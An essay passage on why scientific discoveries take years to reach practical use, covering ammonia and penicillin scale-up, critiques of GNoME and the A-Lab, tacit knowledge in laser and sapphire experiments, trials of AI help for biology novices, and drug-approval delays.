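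BASF opened its plant at Oppau in 1913. Getting such plants to run continuously took more years of work on machines unrelated to the chemistry. The compressors on the market ran for no more than half a day at a stretch and leaked, which is a much more serious problem with hydrogen than with air. Bosch's staff eventually built 3,000-horsepower compressors that ran for six months between cleanings. A stoppage anywhere disrupted the whole plant for hours, and Bosch thought the economics depended entirely on avoiding stoppages.

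The lining required new science, because nobody had known why hot, compressed hydrogen destroys steel. Mittasch's staff found the catalyst, a new kind of substance, by trial and error, and a proper explanation came many years later. The compressors, valves and instruments needed patient engineering. A machine that could have identified the best iron catalyst in 1909 would have saved thousands of tests, but the tubes would still have burst, and the plant might not have opened much sooner.

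### Penicillin: a mold that needed air

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that bacteria had died around a mold on one of his culture plates. He published the observation in 1929, but neither he nor the few others who tried could purify the active substance, penicillin, because it broke down easily, so the discovery did not yet lead to a drug.

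A decade later Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley began working on penicillin at Oxford. Heatley found a way to move it from the acidified broth into a solvent and back into clean water, which left most of the impurities behind. On May 25, 1940, the group infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and treated four with penicillin. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. In February 1941 the group gave penicillin to an Oxford policeman, Albert Alexander, who was dying of an infection. He improved for several days while the doctors recovered penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply ran out and he died in March.

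The Oxford mold yielded about 2 units of penicillin per milliliter of broth (a unit is about 0.6 millionths of a gram). If a patient needed a million units, the group had to grow 500 liters of broth, even if nothing was lost in purification. The mold grew only as a mat on the surface, where it could get air, so deeper vessels did little to help. A tank ten times as large in every dimension holds a thousand times the broth but has only a hundred times the surface. To double production, the group had to double the number of shallow pans.

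Florey and Heatley went to the United States in July 1941 to look for help. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer fed the mold corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and yields rose roughly tenfold. Researchers there also looked for molds that would grow below the surface of the broth, and in 1943 they found an excellent one on a cantaloupe from a Peoria market. Researchers elsewhere exposed its descendants to X-rays and then to ultraviolet light and kept the most productive mutants, which yielded about 500 and then 900 units of penicillin per milliliter. At the higher yield, a million units takes little more than a liter of broth.

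Mold growing throughout a deep tank needs air throughout the tank. Water holds very little dissolved oxygen, so engineers had to blow air through the broth continuously and stir it hard while keeping the foam down. The air had to be sterile, because some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and contamination could ruin a whole tank. Pfizer, then a chemical company in Brooklyn, had learned to do this when it made gluconic acid with another mold. Its penicillin plant opened on March 1, 1944, with 14 tanks of about 7,500 gallons each. American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.663 trillion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

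Penicillin took about 15 years to go from the culture plate to mass production, and for most of the first ten hardly anyone was working on it. The purification and the mouse experiment were new science. The mutant molds drew on the 1920s discovery that X-rays cause mutations. The rest was mostly applying what brewers and acid makers knew to a more delicate organism. Chemists did not settle the structure of penicillin until 1945, after the tanks were running. A large wartime program to make penicillin from simple chemicals instead of mold never produced useful amounts.

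### What "stable" means in GNoME

Haber and Fleming each had a substance but no way to make enough of it. AI systems now propose hundreds of thousands of substances, but nobody has made even one specimen of most of them.

The best-known case is GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals and called 380,000 of them stable. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals, according to the accompanying Nature paper, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023).

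A compound is "stable" here if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. For example, *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining barium oxide with titanium dioxide to make barium titanate, BaTiO₃, releases 262 meV per atom (thousandths of an electronvolt, a unit of energy). Barium titanate therefore has no tendency to break down into those two compounds. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds form the corners of a lower boundary called the *convex hull*. GNoME's 2.2 million structures all fell below the previously known boundary. Once the new structures were also compared with one another, about 380,000 remained on the updated boundary.

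A crystal can pass this test and still not form in a furnace. The calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, where the arrangement with the lowest energy is always the most stable. In a hot furnace, disorder also affects stability, because atoms can be mixed up in far more ways than they can be ordered. Pires and colleagues describe an AI agent that considered SrSnS₂, a candidate for solar cells. Making it from strontium sulfide and tin sulfide would release only 6 meV per atom. If strontium and tin instead share the same positions at random, disorder favors the mixture by kT ln 2 per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000°C that is 76 meV per metal atom, or 38 meV per atom overall, since half the atoms are sulfur. This far exceeds 6 meV, so the likely product is a disordered blend. The calculated energies also have typical errors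 of tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable.

Other laboratories independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, which is good evidence that the method finds real crystals. But those laboratories did not need GNoME to find them, and the 736 are about 0.2% of the structures it predicted to be stable.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and counted 384,870 entries. More than 41,000 contain radioactive elements such as actinium, and a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Many others place nearly identical metals in separate, ordered positions, although in a real crystal the metals would almost certainly be mixed across those positions. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found that every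 one was based on a known crystal structure. One of the ten impressed them, and they did not dismiss the method. They also objected to the word "material", which chemists usually reserve for a compound that has shown some use.

### A robot laboratory and its critics

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was designed to make predicted compounds without human help. Robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the result and measure how it scatters X-rays. The pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software uses it to infer what has formed. Other software takes the first recipes from the published literature and revises them after failures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

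Even the successes took many attempts. The robots tried 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their target. Eleven failures came from reactions too slow for the laboratory's four hours of heating. When people reground some of the failed powders by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made nothing new. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 claimed successes. In half of the 36, the proposed structure fitted the measurements very badly. In two-thirds, the A-Lab had predicted an ordered arrangement of metals, but nothing in the data showed that order, and chemists already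 knew a disordered version. Others had already reported three of the compounds.

One product was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 of them to antimony's 51, so the ordered and disordered versions produce almost identical patterns. The known disordered version, a relative of the pigment Naples Yellow that the ancient Egyptians used, fits the data just as well. For another product, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, X-rays can distinguish the two versions. The predicted ordered structure would add a peak at about 21 degrees, which the A-Lab's pattern lacks.

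Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who designed the A-Lab, responded in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to their platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analyzed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with 4 inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

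That drops the claim of novelty but keeps the claim that the robots made their targets, loosely defined. The loose definition is defensible as a test of whether robots can choose recipes and run furnaces. For anyone who wants new materials, the critics' standard is the right one, because a property calculated for an ordered crystal may not hold for a disordered one, and a known pigment adds nothing to what industry can already buy.

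### Trying the predictions by hand

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida (2026) have since applied the stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined what formed. The targets came from computed databases, not from GNoME, but "stable" means the same thing in both.

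Most of the 34 compounds did not form as predicted. Ten attempts produced disordered relatives of the target, and eleven produced a mixture of other substances. Three produced previously unreported compounds with a structure that one of the databases had predicted. A fourth compound, whose composition was in a 1974 paper, formed with a different structure from the predicted one. Arc melting is quick and cheap, and some of the failures might form by a slower method, so 3 in 34 is a low estimate of the share that chemists could make.

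Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier, far more successful test in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Its designers had kept to a single family whose chemistry they understood well. In another test, on sulfides and selenides, none of 15 formed. The success rate seems to depend heavily on who chooses the targets and what they know about them.

Two of the three new Florida compounds, ZrPt₅Si and TiPt₅Si, are about 90% platinum by weight. The group was testing predictions, not looking for products, but its results show that a compound's predicted stability, measured against the convex hull, has little to do with its cost.

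### Faster planning and faster benches

AI agents have made planning very quick. Pires and colleagues connected Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, to a database of about 15 million crystal calculations and asked it for an untried, non-toxic solar material that could be made in practice. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, it rejected SrSnS₂ for the reason given above and chose Sr₂ZnP₂, which chemists had made once, in 2011, with half of the zinc positions empty. It also wrote a plan for making the material. Checking such a plan requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

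The group also computed how every pair of stable compounds in the database would react. For barium titanate, 688,006 pairs put all their barium and titanium into the product, but only 284 of those leave a by-product that a laboratory can easily remove. Ranking recipes by the energy they release did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions use substances that nobody handles in air. To compensate, the agent has to draw on published papers and notes on laboratory practice.

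Other groups have put AI in charge of experiments. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work, and found that good films form only between 650 and 690°C. *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes an NC State laboratory that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. Mittasch's staff did the same kind of search with 20 ovens and a lot of labor. Some systems need more supervision. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's goals into instructions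 for a robot and checks its own work, but still needs an expert to oversee it.

These systems can shorten the parts of scale-up that consist of trying many small variations, such as finding a catalyst or a growing temperature. They have not yet encountered a fault like the one in Bosch's tubes, which were larger than any bench apparatus and failed only after 80 hours at full pressure. Engineers discover such a fault when they build the large version and run it.

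None of these projects reports a product on sale, or even a pilot plant. The A-Lab makes several grams of powder at a time, enough to test in a small device. Someone would still have to show that a compound is useful, find affordable ingredients, and make it by the kilogram and then by the ton with the same purity. But GNoME is only three years old, and ammonia needed four years even with a large company behind it and farmers waiting for the product. The lack of a product so far is therefore only weak evidence that AI-proposed materials won't succeed in the long run.

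### A paper to leave out

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to fill this gap in the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* claimed to measure what AI had done for scientists in an industrial materials laboratory. The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress all cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

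MIT disavowed the paper on May 16, 2025. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Privacy rules kept MIT from disclosing the outcome of its internal review. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, had raised concerns with the university, and they said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

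The paper had not passed peer review when others began to cite it. It probably spread so far in six months because it offered precise figures on a question where almost nobody else had any. Estimates of AI's effect on industrial research from that period may rest on this paper, so it is worth checking their sources before using them.

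## Knowledge that is not written down

Victorian toolmakers could have filled in much of what Babbage's drawings left out, because they knew it from experience. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, coined the term *tacit knowledge* for this kind of know-how. His book The Tacit Dimension starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that the philosophy blog post *Tacit knowledge* (2020) calls his manifesto. Most people can recognize a friend's face, for instance, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd.

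Polanyi wrote about knowledge that people can't fully put into words, but readers often have trouble simply because people haven't written down what they know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi include both kinds when they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", in a passage quoted by Physics Today. The distinction matters a great deal for AI, because a machine could learn what people simply haven't recorded once they wrote it down, but more reading won't help with knowledge that nobody can write down.

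### Why know-how stays unwritten

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying physicists at work in the early 1970s, describes three kinds of tacit knowledge in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted by what keeps people from writing them down. People could describe *relational* tacit knowledge if they made the effort, but an expert may not realize what a beginner needs to hear, and the beginner may not know what to ask. *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body, like a cyclist's ability to balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge lies in a community's practices, and people learn it by taking part. In one of Collins's examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding whether a loaf is good enough depends on what other people expect of bread.

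In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins writes that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no foreseeable way to do this with collective knowledge, though he allows that some genius might find one tomorrow. The three kinds are easy to confuse because most real skills involve all of them, and because people learn each kind by spending time with someone who has it.

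A secret is different because its holder could share it but chooses not to, and it may already be written down. Collins counts secrets as relational knowledge because an outsider has to get them from the person who knows. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that such cases show how blurred the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. It is still useful to treat secrets separately because a single leak can end a secret but can't spread know-how that no one has put into words.

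### A laser nobody could build from the journals

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. The laser needs an electric discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to jump across in a narrow arc. No laboratory was known to have got beyond about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defense laboratory announced a laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It sent the current across the laser beam instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The Canadian laboratory had first run one in 1968 but kept it secret for two years.

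The laser was small and cheap. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes how other laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he looked for every British laboratory that had built one or was trying to, asking each for the names of others. To check his list, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, and searched research grant applications and papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He found seven in total, five university departments and two government laboratories, and interviewed the scientists at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories that had passed the design to Britain.

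None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. The helpers also needed to have built one themselves. Collins twice heard of people who had failed to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never made the laser.

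In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one detail that the written accounts had failed to convey. A circuit diagram shows a wire connecting the capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, to the top electrode, but it doesn't show how long the wire should be. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. A longer wire has more inductance, a tendency to oppose changes in current. Too much inductance slows the pulse, and this laser depends on a very short one, so the devices built from the diagram looked like lasers but didn't lase. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

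The electrodes caused the opposite trouble. In one version of the laser, they had a special curved shape. The laboratory that supplied the design described the shape with a set of equations and gave the impression that it had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found the shape impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both groups' lasers worked. Collins thought better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

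### Unwritten or unwritable?

In 1974 Collins argued that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle". His laser study is weak evidence for that, because a short instruction would have solved each of the two problems ("Keep the lead from the capacitor short" and "banister rail will do").

Part of the trouble was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British university groups worried that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas and get ahead. They let visitors in, but some showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

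In other cases nobody had the knowledge yet. One of the laser's developers had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. Some laboratories avoided demonstrating their big lasers because the lasers worked perhaps one day in five. The developers had habits that sometimes produced a working laser, and a visitor could copy all of them, useful or not, but the developers couldn't have written down which habits mattered because they didn't know.

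Laboratories could also learn to build the laser without contact with the inventors. A British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it.

The written accounts also improved. By the time of his study, one article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university laboratory had started to build a laser from it, beginning with a phone call to the authors to check that the tolerances were right. Canadian firms had also begun selling finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to make its own. A buyer doesn't need to know about the lead, because the manufacturer has already put the capacitor in the right place.

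Almost forty years later, in his reply to the reviewers, Collins himself classed a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational, the kind that people can make explicit "at least a bit at a time". So the laser study mostly shows knowledge that nobody had written down yet. Such knowledge can still take a lot of work to acquire, because an experiment has too many details to list, and it's hard to know which ones belong in the instructions until somebody has failed.

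### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins found a longer delay in work on sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted a material with a high quality factor, or Q, meaning that it rings for a long time after something sets it vibrating. A team at Moscow State University had reported a Q of 400 million. At that Q, the ringing of a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second takes about 53 minutes to fall to about 37% of its starting strength. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the same fall takes less than 7 minutes.

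To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating and times how quickly the vibration dies away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp holding the thread or the remaining air, and every leak makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q. A poor experiment is therefore much more likely to give a result that is too low than too high.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that wanted to match the Russian result. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them, but they still didn't get a high Q. He left them a piece of sapphire, and over three weeks they tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his records and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

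The Glasgow group kept going because a week of watching the Russian at work had convinced them that he was careful and honest. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week in which the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

The visits changed several of the group's habits:

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What they learned | Why print had not taught them |
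|---|---|---|---|
| Length of thread | About as long as in a full-size detector | As short as possible | A Russian book had a drawing of a short thread, but it looked like a simplified diagram |
| Vacuum | 2.5 hours of pumping before every run | Half the time, except for the final measurement | Papers seldom describe the exploratory runs |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | The Russians had found the best silk by trial and error |
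| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the skin | The book recommended pork fat, but no words describe the right amount |
| Repetition | Accept a result that recurs over a morning | Keep making tiny changes for days | Papers rarely say how many attempts failed |

The Russian book had already recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, but a reader could easily take that for a minor remark. The Glasgow group learned how much the grease mattered by seeing how much trouble the Russian took over it. He would draw the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group copied him and found that this worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

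Collins attributes "at least some" of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge. The delay also arose partly because Western physicists had few ties with Russian colleagues, and some suspected that the Moscow team had special crystals developed for the military. An Australian group reported its own high measurement, using tungsten wire, only a month after Glasgow's success. Since more than one method worked, Western groups might have succeeded sooner without the Russian technique if they had trusted the Russian measurement and kept trying.

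Collins also sorted what the Glasgow group had learned into types. The Russians might have withheld some of it or left it out for lack of space, some had seemed too obvious or unimportant to mention, and there was some they could only show. He found nothing in the deepest category, abilities that people pick up without knowing how, as children learn grammar. He proposed that papers state how many attempts a result had taken and how often the experiment still failed. The Moscow team could have reported this in a sentence or two, and it might have kept other laboratories from giving up after a morning.

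### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

If know-how is held by people, a society can lose it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that even nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented", although many people believe this is impossible.

Their argument starts from the claim that building a weapon takes skills that textbooks don't contain. Physicists in the wartime American program expected the design work to be easy, and for that reason one advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

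The next claim is that documents can't replace those skills. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain's project also took longer than the American one.

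These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. As MacKenzie and Spinardi note, the Soviet program also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years weren't due to missing know-how alone. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought their experience home, which should have given Britain a head start if experience was the main bottleneck. Britain may have lacked skills that these scientists hadn't practiced, or something else.

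Finally, they argue that these skills disappear when the people who have them retire or die without training successors. This is the strongest part of their argument. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling quickly. The designers insisted that their computer programs had not removed the need for human judgment.

After a long enough break, then, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent them instead of copying them. A ban on testing alone might cause some of this loss of knowledge. But the physics would survive in textbooks, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device reasonably quickly. People starting again would also know that a bomb could be built, which the first designers did not.

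Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider "unmaking", in which a country also dismantles the materials and institutions of its weapons program and changes what the weapons mean to people. This seems more realistic than relying on the loss of knowledge alone, because a government that kept the factories, the budget and the desire for weapons could train new designers. Losing the old ones would delay it by years but not end its capability. More generally, a working technology needs continued practice, without which it can slip back toward a scientific insight.

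### What a model can learn from the records

One worry about AI is that language models learn mainly from text, so they miss whatever people leave out of it. Burns's *What Documents Cannot Do* draws on Polanyi to argue that if people know more than they can tell, documents will always communicate science incompletely. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and "not from reading the entire internet". A model trained on every article about the TEA laser available in 1971 would have had about as much information as the groups whose lasers didn't work.

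But a model can use more than articles. AAMC's *Medical school lab scientists get a new partner* describes AI agents that search a laboratory's past experiments to help design new ones. Such records contain much of what journals leave out. The Glasgow notebooks, for example, recorded whose skin had greased the thread for each run. Pictures can help too. A photograph of a working TEA laser would have shown where the capacitor was, and a model that can interpret images might have pointed out its position.

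Access to the records isn't enough, though, if the model can't tell which details matter. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions from real biology laboratories. It gave AI agents everything on record before each decision, hid what the laboratory did next, and asked the agents to choose the next step. It scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's own choice. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

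One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. Similarly, the Glasgow group had a book that mentioned pork fat but didn't know how much the fat mattered. The test is small, with one attempt per task, and it assumes that the laboratory chose well, so an agent with a better idea than the scientists would lose points. Even so, the hints suggest that the missing skill is mostly judgment about what to look at, and it seems possible to put that judgment into words.

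### Novices at the bench

A model could also get around the limits of text by coaching a person, who can describe what went wrong and send photographs. Researchers have tested this with beginners in biology, largely because they fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. But it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work.

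Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the work of producing a virus. They received only safety training and, before being assigned to groups, four hours of instruction on using language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

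| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result shows no benefit from the models, but so few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

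The group with AI did slightly better on other measures. It outperformed the other group on four of the five tasks and finished cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing) about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or even done some harm, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

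The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners in the group without AI managed it with no mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and for this skill at least, learning from videos was often enough.

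Failure at the bench need not mean a lack of manual skill either. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task in which people first had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI seemed to have chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. Since 12 people completed the task, this raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%.

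The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the others might not have reached 41% even with the right materials. But the models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of what looked like a tacit-knowledge barrier in 2025 was the models' ordinary errors, and better models have already removed part of it. We won't know how much difference this makes to beginners until someone repeats the trial.

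The effect is much larger for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Practicing scientists seem to have a similar experience. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

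### Finding the trick again

An AI system that can run experiments may be able to learn unwritten details without anyone telling it. The British and French laboratories that nearly matched the Canadians relied largely on their own trials, and the Moscow team also found its silk by trial. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model came up with a mechanism that was new to them. It learned from the results of each round, including details it could not have found in any article.

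Rediscovering unwritten knowledge takes as long as the experiments take. If a sapphire run needs an hour of pumping, a cleverer experimenter may need fewer runs but still has to wait an hour for each one. Rediscovery also works best when success is obvious. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so experimenters could easily see whether a change had helped. Learning by trial and error is much harder when the effect of a mistake shows up months later.

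Bodily skill may matter less to a machine than to a person, because a machine can often do the job in a different way. A pump, for example, can spread the right amount of grease evenly without a sense of touch. But robots that handle ordinary laboratory equipment are still at an early stage. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model for controlling laboratory robots that was tested mostly in simulation, plus four tasks on one real robot arm. The paper calls the remaining gap to real laboratory work "substantial".

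Automated laboratories have an advantage over the scientists Collins studied because they can routinely record every run, including the failures. Anyone with access to the records can see how many attempts a result took, without relying on someone to admit it. A second laboratory with the same equipment could start from those records instead of sending someone to watch for a week. Companies may still keep their records secret from rivals.

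## Regulation and the time it takes to test a medicine

A medicine's faults can take months or years to appear, and some appear only in people. Most countries also forbid companies to sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. People who blame regulation for the slow arrival of new drugs often combine two different delays. *Permission delay* is the time a company spends waiting for an official decision after the evidence is ready. *Evidence delay* is the time it takes to find out whether the drug works and is safe, which a careful doctor would want to know even if the law didn't require approval.

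Testing and regulatory review have both delayed zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy it in December 2022, when it was ready for the last phase of trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda bets $4B upfront on Nimbus' phase 3-ready prospect*. Takeda had good results from that phase three years later, AJMC (2025) reported. The FDA began a review in September 2026 that should end in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Of the 51 months between the purchase agreement and the expected end of the review, gathering evidence took about 36, preparing the application and finishing a comparison with a rival drug took nine, and the review accounts for the other six.

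The two delays overlap somewhat, because regulators also influence how large and long a trial has to be. If the FDA demands more evidence than a careful doctor would, the extra time is permission delay. That extra time is hard to estimate because nobody sees the trial a company would have run without a regulator.

### What each phase tests

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarizes the FDA's description of them:

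| Phase | Participants | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| II | As many as several hundred patients | Are there signs that it helps, and what side effects does it cause? | A few months to two years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Is it an improvement on other treatments, and does it stay safe in a large group? | One to four years | About 25–30% |

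Phase I volunteers are often healthy, so testing a drug on them can't show whether it treats a disease. Later trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to an inactive copy, called a placebo, and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got which. Otherwise, the effects of patients' or doctors' hopes, or of a difference between the two groups, could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

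The number of participants grows because rare harms usually don't show up in small groups. Suppose a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000. If 100 people take it in a trial, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will be injured (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If 3,000 people take it, the chance of at least one such injury is about 95%.

For a cancer drug, the three phases take 10.8 years on average, according to an estimate cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Some of that time passes between trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that both the trials and the gaps between them got longer across the industry in 2025. Total development time was as long as at any point in the past decade, although AI was expected to shorten it.

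### How AI-discovered drugs have done

The analysis most people still quote is from 2024, when Jayatunga and colleagues examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The usual success rates were 40–65% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II, so the AI drugs looked much better than usual in Phase I and about the same in Phase II.

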